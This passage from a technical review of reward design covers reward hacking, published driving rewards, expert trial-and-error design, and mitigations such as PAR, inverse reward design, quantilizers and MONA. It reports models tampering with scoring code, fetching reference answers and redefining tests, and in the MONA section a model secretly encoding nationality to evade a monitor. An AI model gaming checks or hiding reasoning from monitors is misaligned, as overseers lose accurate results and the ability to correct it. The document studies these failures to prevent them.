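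The instructions for that personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To explain the rest, OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward was meant to encourage the playful Nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets it gave higher scores to the responses with those words, which are one easily repeated sign of playfulness.

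OpenAI used this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reuse a model's responses as examples for later training. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many goblin mentions in its training examples. OpenAI therefore had to filter the training data as well as remove the reward. The explanation is plausible, although OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward.

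Both cases involve extra reward terms, but neither involves feedback at every step. Users rate whole responses, and OpenAI compared whole responses when it looked for goblins. The cases are therefore evidence about the effects of adding imperfect terms to a reward, not about the effects of giving rewards more often.

Models also game checks on finished work. In 2025 METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that several models had raised their scores on programming and research tasks by altering the scoring code or finding the reference answer. Like the coding model that redefined its own tests, they didn't need partial credit to do this. METR observed models that were already trained, so its report doesn't establish which rewards led to this behavior. It does show that going back to outcome checks wouldn't end the problem.

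### Why the cases give no failure rate

A single case can prove that a kind of failure happens, and a good account of the case shows how. But any list of cases leaves out most of the rewards that worked.

The count of failures is also unreliable. Popov and colleagues mentioned their failure in a single sentence of a paper about something else, and other designers presumably correct such mistakes without reporting them. But people retell a striking failure for years. Most people who have heard of the flipped brick have probably not heard that the robot later learned to stack.

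Lists of cases also mix different problems. Krakovna and colleagues include a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. They point out that whether such behaviour is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. An agent that finds an unexpected way to score may please someone using a game to test a learning algorithm, but not someone who wants bricks stacked.

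A better way to estimate how common mistakes are is to choose a set of rewards first and then examine all of them.

### Rewards published for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward design in 19 papers on training cars to drive. They included every such paper they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from more specialized ones. For ten of the papers, they worked out the reward function in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. They then applied eight sanity checks, which a designer can use before choosing a learning algorithm. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

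| Sanity check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of behaving, without a guarantee that they are safe | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A worse drive that earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 gave more for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
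| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | One clear example |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward ignores | Not counted |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes made only because the agent then performed better | All 8 whose authors described their process |
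| Incomplete description | Missing details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms rewarded behaviours such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and steering straight. These are usually good habits, but each is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues admit that deciding what counts as shaping is partly subjective, because none of the eight papers they examined in detail separated the bonus from the true reward. Only one of the papers discussed any harm from shaping. The reward encouraged its racing car to stay in the middle of the track, and the car always tried to do so instead of taking the best line.

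A designer can do the second and third checks on paper. Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the car earns 1 point per kilometre but loses 3 points for a collision, which ends the trip. A parked car earns 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2. Almost everyone would rather leave the car parked than crash it, so this reward function fails the check on preference order.

Raising the penalty to 20 fixes the order, because crashing halfway is now worth −15. The check on risk tolerance then asks how often a car could crash before it would do just as well to stay parked. If $p$ is the probability of completing a trip, the two are equal when

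$$10p - 15(1-p) = 0,$$

which gives $p = 0.6$. At that rate the car completes 1.5 trips for every crash. It drives 15 km on the successful trips and 5 km on the failed one, or 20 km per collision. So a car that crashed every 21 km would still earn more by driving than by staying parked. The answer is the same as the penalty because each kilometre earns 1 point and each collision costs 20. A designer who wanted to allow only one collision per million kilometres would need a penalty of a million points.

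Knox and colleagues did the same calculation for nine published reward functions and compared the results with estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest of the nine would favour driving at 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. That gap is far too large to be explained by the roughness of the drunk-driver estimate or by the inclusion of one paper about a racing video game, where real road safety is irrelevant.

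These results don't mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. In the example with a 3-point penalty, a car earns 10 points for arriving and 2 for crashing halfway, so a car that can drive well earns more by arriving. The flaw matters when a car drives badly, because crashing halfway on every trip would still earn more than staying parked, and training would encourage the car to keep driving.

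Small penalties also have a practical use early in training, when the agent crashes constantly and a penalty of a million points per crash may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this but note that the designer could start with a small penalty and raise it to the true value as the driving improves.

Rewarding distance can also go wrong without any crashes. A car that always stops exactly halfway covers the same share of the route on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, so both earn the same reward for progress. Knox and colleagues write that they would much rather use the service that sometimes cancels than the one that always leaves them halfway to work. A sparse reward for arriving would distinguish the two.

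They found no blatant loopholes like the one the circling boat exploited, and they suspect that the designers had removed them by trial and error before publishing. If so, a published reward function reveals little about how many earlier versions failed, and it may work only under the conditions in which its designer tested it.

### Experts writing a reward by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues tested that last possibility in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then studied the process in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true reward is 1 for every step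 on which the agent isn't hungry.

A designer in this world chooses only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues first tried 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, training ten agents on each. They ranked the functions by the total number of steps during training on which the agents weren't hungry. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of only 0.07. This means that for about 54% of pairs of reward functions, the same one ranked higher at both settings, which is hardly more often than by chance.

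With only ten agents per function, some of this disagreement must be luck, but the differences remained when the researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it avoided hunger on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but on only about 13,000 at 0.99. The rankings also depended on the algorithm. Across 107 human-written reward functions, they were uncorrelated or nearly so for most pairs of algorithms. For two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the sparse true reward.

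Thirty participants in the second part of the study wrote those functions. Booth and colleagues call them experts because they had used reinforcement learning in research or passed an in-depth course on it. Most were PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. All but one used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward.

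The researchers then computed the best policy under each participant's final reward function and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the true reward. This test doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, since even a perfect optimizer would follow a bad policy if the reward favoured it. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts wrote a reward function that failed in at least some layouts of a world with 16 or 36 cells.

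The most common cause was the habit of ranking the four combinations of hunger and thirst from worst to best and assigning numbers to match. Most of the experts (83%) did this, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up these numbers over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. Each number seems reasonable, but the agent gets the highest total reward by staying at the water and drinking repeatedly.

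When food and water are nine steps apart, an agent that leaves the water has only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. If it succeeds, it can eat for about ten steps and earn about 10 points, but it then loses about 9 points walking back hungry and thirsty. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and takes no risk. The 0.3 reflects the participant's reasoning that not being thirsty is better than not being hungry, but the agent receives it repeatedly, much as the bicycle received its bonus on every circle.

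Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means that a reward function suits one algorithm at the expense of others. They trained new agents on every reward function the participants had tried, about four each on average, using standard versions of three algorithms. Fifteen of 22 participants (68%) had rejected a function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. In one case, the agents avoided hunger on about 138,000 of a million training steps with a rejected function, but on only about 1,000 with the final one.

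The 68% figure is easy to misread because a reward function could count as overfit and still have worked well for the participant who wrote it. The researchers ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen. Participants also had to train only one good agent, so they had no reason to care whether their reward would suit other algorithms. Overfitting is a problem mainly when other people reuse a reward function, for instance to compare a new algorithm with the one its designer used.

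Both studies examined rewards that people had written by hand. Some researchers instead use a program to search for a reward function. Booth and colleagues note that such searches usually fix the reward first and then tune everything else, which may be a mistake if the best reward depends on those other choices. The same concern applies when a language model writes a reward function and revises it based on the agent's performance, because that is also trial and error. Neither study tested rewards written in this way.

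## Design principles and how far each has been tested

Researchers have proposed about a dozen rules that would let designers rely less on trial and error. Some change the reward, some change how the agent interprets it, and some limit how the training algorithm optimizes it. The evidence ranges from a proof that holds in every environment to a preliminary test on one small model.

### Rules for writing the reward

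The best-established rule is to give shaping bonuses in potential-based form. This removed the profitable loops in the maze experiments, but it doesn't correct an error in the base reward. The original guarantee also assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma examines whether the guarantee still holds with features of modern training such as replay buffers, which store past experience for reuse. If the potential has changed since the algorithm stored a step, the old bonus may no longer cancel against the new ones.

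A simpler way to stop loops is to reward each milestone only once. Suppose the designer of the ten-step corridor gives a reward of 0.1 only when the agent gets closer to the goal than it has been before. Walking to the goal is still worth 1.87. Pacing at the start is now worth 0.1 instead of 5.03, and walking almost to the goal and pacing there is worth 0.86 instead of 5.41. The agent has to observe which milestones it has already reached. Otherwise, it can't tell why the same step from the same position sometimes earns a bonus and sometimes doesn't.

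Without discounting, this rule is very close to potential-based shaping. If the potential is the total value of the milestones collected so far, it rises by 0.1 at each new milestone and never falls, so both methods give the same bonuses until the episode ends. The shaping theorem then requires deducting their total, whereas an agent rewarded for milestones keeps the bonuses. One-time milestones can therefore distort an episode's return by at most their combined value.

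That limit holds only if the designer has written a fixed list. A language model that earns credit for each new reasoning step can always write another one, so rewarding each step only once doesn't prevent padding. The case for one-time milestones is mainly arithmetical. Clay and colleagues rewarded a fixed list of steps in their experiment on a single competition problem, but they didn't compare this with a version that rewarded the same step repeatedly.

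### Keeping partial credit below success

Since the agent keeps its milestone rewards, designers often add a second rule that all the partial credit together must be worth less than success. This is meant to stop the agent from settling for partial progress. The rule matters when the agent can't collect the partial credit and still reach the goal, for example because taking the credit ends the episode or uses up its battery.

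Suppose success is worth 1, partial credit is worth 0.3, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent can take the 0.3 now or succeed $n$ steps later, which is worth $0.99^n$. It prefers the partial credit when

$$0.99^n < 0.3, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.3}{\ln 0.99} \approx 119.8.$$

So a margin that looks generous disappears once success is 120 or more steps away. For a task that takes 500 steps, the designer must keep the partial credit below about 0.0066, which may be too little to teach the agent anything. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 moves the crossover for a credit of 0.3 to about 1,200 steps.

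Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the problem with distance but leaves one with risk. An agent might have a choice between a certain reward of 0.3 and attempting the full task, which gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the attempt is worth 0.25 on average, so the agent learns never to attempt the task. Because training compares average scores, this can happen even when every successful attempt outscores every failed one, as in the reward that *Tev* uses for software agents. A cap has to allow for the agent's chance of success as well as the delay, and early in training that chance is often close to zero.

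The cap also has to apply to the total reward over an episode. In the brick-stacking study, agents earned at most half as much per step for an unstacked brick as for a stacked one, but one agent still learned to hold the brick without stacking it. Designers can check a cap on paper before training, as with the sanity checks for driving rewards, but they need rough estimates of how long the task takes and how often the agent will fail.

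### Paying for the process only when the outcome is right

Outcome gating gives process reward only if the final answer passes a check, so partial credit can't compete with success. When step scores are summed, a response made up only of thinking steps can outscore a correct solution, but with gating it earns nothing. The process score then only distinguishes between correct answers, which is still useful because an outcome check can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess.

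Gating makes the reward sparse again exactly where the designer needed it to be dense, so it can't help a model that never succeeds. A model can also still pad its correct answers if the designer adds up the step scores. Finally, any mistakes in the outcome check carry over to the process reward. With gating, the repetitive answers that the check wrongly accepted in one PURE run would have earned their process reward as well.

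The evidence for gating is indirect. Liu and colleagues report that outcome-level rewards can do better than process rewards in reinforcement learning, possibly because process reward models have too few labelled steps to learn from and give noisier scores. PURE's most successful runs added the two kinds of reward together, so a wrong answer with convincing steps could still earn credit. A direct test would have to compare adding and gating with the same reward model, on problems of varying difficulty.

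### Bounding the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose limiting how much an agent can gain from very high scores. Their "shaping" transforms the score from a learned reward model instead of adding a bonus. They argue that the reward should have an upper and a lower bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), first scores an answer $y$ and an answer to the same prompt from a reference model. It then trains on

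$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}},$$

where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the two scores. Under the usual model of preferences, this is the probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when the new answer scores 2 points higher, 0.982 at 4 points and 0.9997 at 8.

An agent that raises its lead from 4 points to 8 therefore gains only 0.018 in reward instead of 4. This makes the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model much more effective. In the main experiments, that penalty was 0.005 per unit of KL divergence. At that rate, the extra 4 points outweigh the penalty for up to 800 additional units of divergence with the raw score, but only about 3.5 with PAR.

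The researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on general instructions and compared its answers with those of the same model before reinforcement learning. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the training data.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clip the score to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
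| Standardize the score | 0.03% |
| Logarithm of a similar curve, with no lower bound | 47.6% |
| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescale by the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely even though it sets a bound at every moment. A likely reason is that the running mean rises with the agent's scores and raises the upper limit, so the agent always has more to gain. In another test, a fixed ceiling of 5 points reduced hacking.

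PAR doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, because a higher raw score always gives a higher PAR score. It does reduce the advantage of answer styles that score very high only some of the time. Suppose one style always scores 2 points above the reference, while another scores 8 points above it half the time and 2 points below it otherwise. The second has a higher average raw score (3 points above the reference versus 2) but a lower average PAR score (0.56 versus 0.88). If the second style always scored 8 points above the reference, its PAR score would be higher too.

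Fu and colleagues also tested PAR on a dialogue dataset with four base models. Three of them hacked the reward when trained on the raw score, and two of those collapsed, but all three remained stable with PAR. The fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, did about equally well with both. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which fits the researchers' explanation that very large rewards mainly harm the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict returns and that GRPO doesn't use. PAR had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint, so its main benefit is to give developers more time to stop training before quality falls. Most of the evidence comes from language-model judges, although two of the researchers also compared 200 pairs of answers themselves and found similar win rates.

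These tests used one score per response. When a reward arrives at every step, limiting the size of each reward isn't enough, because small rewards can add up. In the corridor, the bonus never exceeded 0.1, but the agent could still collect 5.41 in total.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

The rules so far assume that the designer knows what might go wrong, whereas *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes the designer does not. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the agent should treat it as evidence about what the designer wants in those situations and remain uncertain about others. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't reflect how she would want the robot to treat it.

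The method assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed. It works as follows.

1. The designer supplies the proxy weights $\tilde w$ and the training environment she had in mind.
2. The algorithm works out how a robot would behave there under the proxy, and records the expected feature totals $\tilde\phi$.
3. For each candidate $w$ for the true weights, it calculates how good that behaviour would be, $w\cdot\tilde\phi$, compared with what other proxies would have achieved. This gives a probability for each candidate:

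$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

4. It draws a sample of candidates from this distribution.
5. In a new environment, the robot chooses the route that does best when each cell is scored by the least favourable candidate in the sample.

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of a candidate before seeing the proxy, $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is assumed to be, and $Z(w)$ accounts for the other proxies the designer could have chosen. Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so the method approximates it.

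Suppose each dirt cell gives a reward of −0.1, and the robot can cross four dirt cells and one lava cell or go around over eight dirt cells. The proxy gives lava a weight of 0, so a robot that takes it literally crosses the lava for a total of −0.4 instead of −0.8. But the training environment had no lava, so lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 would all have led to the same behaviour there, and the proxy's weight of 0 isn't evidence that 0 is right. A robot that plans for the worst case expects −10.4 from the short route and goes around. Averaging the three weights wouldn't help, because the average is 0 and the robot would cross the lava again.

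The same reasoning applies when two measurements agree in training but disagree later. In one test, two sensors each identified the terrain correctly during training, but in the new environment one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The algorithm could not determine which sensor the designer cared about, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

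Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where 5% of the test cells were lava. Robots using it entered lava less often than robots that optimized the proxy as given, even when they received only raw observations and had no feature that identified lava. Every method did worse when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

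Under worst-case planning, adding a constant to a feature changes which option looks worst, so the robot has to measure rewards relative to a reference point. In preliminary comparisons, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best as the reference point. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would make better use of the robot's uncertainty.

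For dense rewards, the more serious problem is inverse reward design's central assumption that the proxy leads to good behaviour in the training environment. This is false for the pacing robot and for the boat that circled in a lagoon, both of which failed in the environment their designers had in mind. Inverse reward design would treat pacing as evidence that the designer wanted pacing. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), relaxes the restrictions on the true reward but explicitly keeps this assumption. Inverse reward design therefore suits a proxy that works where its designer tested it but may fail elsewhere.

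### Repairing a proxy from comparisons

When the proxy reward already fails in training, the agent needs human feedback about the failure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's reward and learn a correction $g$ from people's judgements, using a reference policy for contrast. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps.

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
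2. Run both the trained policy and the reference policy, and pair up their episodes.
3. Ask a person which episode in each pair is better, and add the answers to those from earlier rounds.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers.

There are usually many corrections that fit. If the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the algorithm can raise the reward for the better episode or lower it for the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most harmful errors to be overestimates, so they favour the second option, by minimizing

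$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr]}_{\text{ranked correctly}} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\bigl[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\bigr]}_{\text{ranked wrongly}}.$$

The first term measures disagreement with the judgements. The second discourages changes to episodes that the proxy already ranked correctly, and the third discourages changes to the better episode in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. Bars denote averages over pairs, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode. Both weights shrink over the rounds, so the method can still correct underestimates.

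In the corridor, suppose the reference policy walks to the goal and the trained policy paces at the start. The original one-sided bonus gives these episodes values of 1.87 and 5.03, but a person prefers the first. Only the pacing episode contains backward steps, so the correction can lower its value by penalizing them. A penalty of 0.07 per backward step lowers the value of pacing at the start to about 1.54, but pacing next to the goal still has a value of about 2.20. The next policy may therefore pace there, and it would take a second round of judgements to raise the penalty to 0.08, which makes walking to the goal the better choice. The method has then recovered most of the missing penalty for retreating, and nobody had to identify the mistake.

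The tests covered the traffic, pandemic, diabetes and tomato simulations, with three runs per method. Within the allowed number of judgements, this method finished level with or ahead of every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. It was also well ahead after two rounds in every setting except traffic. Removing the two extra terms from the formula made the results worse and less stable.

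The judgements came from the simulators' true rewards, with some random errors, and each compared two complete episodes. An episode in the diabetes simulation has 5,760 steps, and a person probably could not compare two of them reliably. The correction also covers only the failures that the trained policies have shown so far. This may be why longer training on the repaired diabetes reward eventually made performance worse.

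### Limiting the policies or the optimisation

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that designers have to limit the possible policies, control the optimization, or use methods that don't optimize a reward. Caps, gates and bounds generally change how the reward ranks policies, so it remains hackable in the strict sense, although the losses may be smaller.

Early stopping is the simplest form of control. The angle-based stopping rule needs an estimate of how wrong the proxy is. Most developers instead watch a separate measure of quality, but one isn't always available. Fu and colleagues suggest an easier method, stopping when the PAR reward levels off. In their experiments, answers were still good at that point. The raw score can't be used this way because it keeps rising while the answers get worse. However, the PAR formula itself partly causes the levelling off, so it doesn't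 show by itself that the answers are still good. A developer who tests too rarely may also miss a sudden drop like those in the traffic simulation.

The bound for correlated proxies supports penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy, but the reference policy has to be good enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training on the unrepaired proxy with the best of these penalties did worse than their repair method, because the reference policies were too weak. Their method uses the reference policy only for comparison, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy was randomly initialized.

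A penalty based on KL divergence has a further weakness when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of this case by Kwa and colleagues. Suppose the reference model writes a certain meaningless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. If training raises the answer's probability to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Bounding the reward between 0 and 1 limits the gain to 0.001, so it works well alongside a KL penalty.

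### Quantilizers

Skalse and colleagues mention quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, as a possible alternative to reward optimisation. An ordinary optimiser takes the action with the highest proxy reward. A quantilizer ranks a reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities under that policy add up to $q$, and samples from them in proportion to those probabilities.

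No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If $c(a)$ is any harm that the proxy ignores, and it is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[c(a)].$$

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is, only that the reference policy seldom causes it.

The household robot that sometimes swept everything off the table illustrates the choice of $q$, because its camera ranked sweeping highest.

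| Method | Tidy | Sweep the table | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49.5% | 1% | 0.475 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.5$ | 98% | 2% | 0.94 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 90% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | 0% | 100% | −2 |

With $q = 0.5$, the robot does nearly as well as one that always tidies. Reducing $q$ makes the robot follow the proxy more closely, and at $q = 0.01$ the protection is gone. A designer who doesn't know how often the reference policy does something harmful can't choose $q$ reliably.

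The guarantee also weakens over long episodes if the agent quantilizes each action separately. With $q = 0.5$, a harmful sequence of ten actions could become up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as under the reference policy. Choosing among whole episodes avoids this, but the agent has to generate many of them and can do no better than the best episode the reference policy sometimes produces. The support for quantilizers here is a short proof, and Skalse and colleagues don't test them.

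### Short-horizon training with approval

Many exploits of dense rewards involve an action that is worthless by itself but allows the agent to collect more reward later. The pacing robot steps back only because this lets it step forward again. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such plans by training the agent to maximize only the reward for its next action. To give it some foresight, they add the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

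$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \bigl[r_{\text{now}}(s,a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s,a)\bigr].$$

The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but it must judge the action without seeing its actual consequences. Otherwise the agent could again earn approval through a plan that works only because of something it does later.

In the corridor, this removes pacing even with the one-sided bonus of 0.1. A step forward earns 0.1 now and a step back earns nothing, so the agent always steps forward and reaches the goal. In the lava maze, however, straight-line distance would be a poor basis for approval, because an agent that considers only its next step may walk into lava to get closer to the goal. The overseer has to account for later consequences when giving approval, because the algorithm no longer learns to do so.

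Farquhar and colleagues prove that training an agent this way removes the incentive, present in ordinary training, to influence its future states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for example by making a bad action look good.

MONA was tested in three settings designed to allow hacking over several steps. In one, a language model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for the tests' validity and correctness, but not for their thoroughness. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so its code could pass them without solving the problem. Across ten runs with each method, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

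In the second setting, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality secretly, but with MONA it did not. The third setting was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera and then score twice for the same kind of task. Somewhat noisy approval still worked well, but hacking could return when approval depended on observed outcomes.

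MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as flattering a user. It also wouldn't stop a language model from writing empty thinking steps if a process reward model scored each one highly. And the agent can't learn an excellent plan that the overseer doesn't understand, whereas the Go program AlphaGo learned to play a move that experts at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought had limited potential for harm. They intended it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

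### Restricting the direction of updates

The most recent proposal limits how training may change a language model's parameters. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a training run with reward hacking to one without. For each weight matrix, it measures how similar the main direction of change by step 20 is to the main direction of change by step 80, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was around 0.8 in the run without hacking and about 0.2 lower in the run with it.

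Their method first trains the model briefly on clean, supervised examples. It then breaks down the change in each weight matrix into separate directions, ordered by size, and keeps the largest $K$. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient $G$, the change that would raise the reward fastest, with

$$G' = U \Lambda U^{\top} G,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the $K$ directions and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to the larger ones. The model can then only change in ways that resemble what it learned from the clean examples.

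The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole and measured the true reward without the loophole. The other methods in the table, apart from ordinary training, are meant to make training smoother.

| Method | Best true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
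| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Restricted, $K = 1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Restricted, $K = 5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Restricted, $K = 10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All the methods reached a similar peak, but only the restricted models stayed near it. The ordinarily trained model adopted the loophole within about 50 steps, while the model with $K = 1$ had not fully adopted it after 400. Allowing more directions gave the model more freedom to learn but weakened the protection.

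It isn't clear how much of this comes from choosing the right directions. The weights in $\Lambda$ sum to 1, so with ten directions the average weight is only 0.1, which may slow the training as well as redirect it. The comparison doesn't include ordinary training with smaller updates or with the same clean examples. Deng and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole. If an exploit required the same kinds of parameter change as honest reasoning, the restriction wouldn't block it.

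### Methods that don't optimize a reward

Skalse and colleagues' third recommendation is to stop relying on a reward. Besides quantilizers, they suggest imitation learning, in which an agent copies examples of good behaviour, and constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent must stay within set limits while it earns reward. Imitation gives the agent no proxy reward to exploit, but it needs good examples and offers no direct way to surpass them. Constrained reinforcement learning still optimizes a reward, and its limits cover only what the designer thought to forbid.

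| Principle | Mechanism blocked | Type of evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based form | Loops that earn net bonuses | Proof; controlled maze experiments | Errors in the base reward remain |
| One-time milestones | Repeated collection of the same bonus | Arithmetic | The agent can create new milestones or stop after the last one |
| Cap on partial credit | Settling for partial progress | Arithmetic | Success is distant or unlikely |
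| Outcome gating | Credit for failed attempts | Indirect comparisons | The reward is sparse again; the outcome check may be wrong |
| Bounded reward | Pursuit of extreme scores | Language-model experiments | A reliable exploit still scores highest |
| Inverse reward design | Trusting the proxy in unfamiliar situations | Small grid worlds | The proxy already fails in training |
| Repair from preferences | Overrated behaviour that training reveals | Four simulators with simulated judgements | Longer training can find new errors |
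| Early stopping | Decline late in training | Proof; simulations; language-model training curves | Lost reward; sudden drops |
| Staying near a reference policy | Large changes in behaviour | Proof; experiments in five settings | The reference policy is weak, or the penalty has the wrong strength |
| Quantilizers | Concentrating on rare, high-scoring actions | Proof | Harm can multiply over many steps |
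| MONA | Exploits that need several steps | Proof about incentives; three purpose-built settings | Single-step exploits remain; good plans may be lost |
| Restricted parameter updates | Drift away from what clean examples taught | One small model with one kind of loophole | Needs clean examples; more directions weaken the protection |
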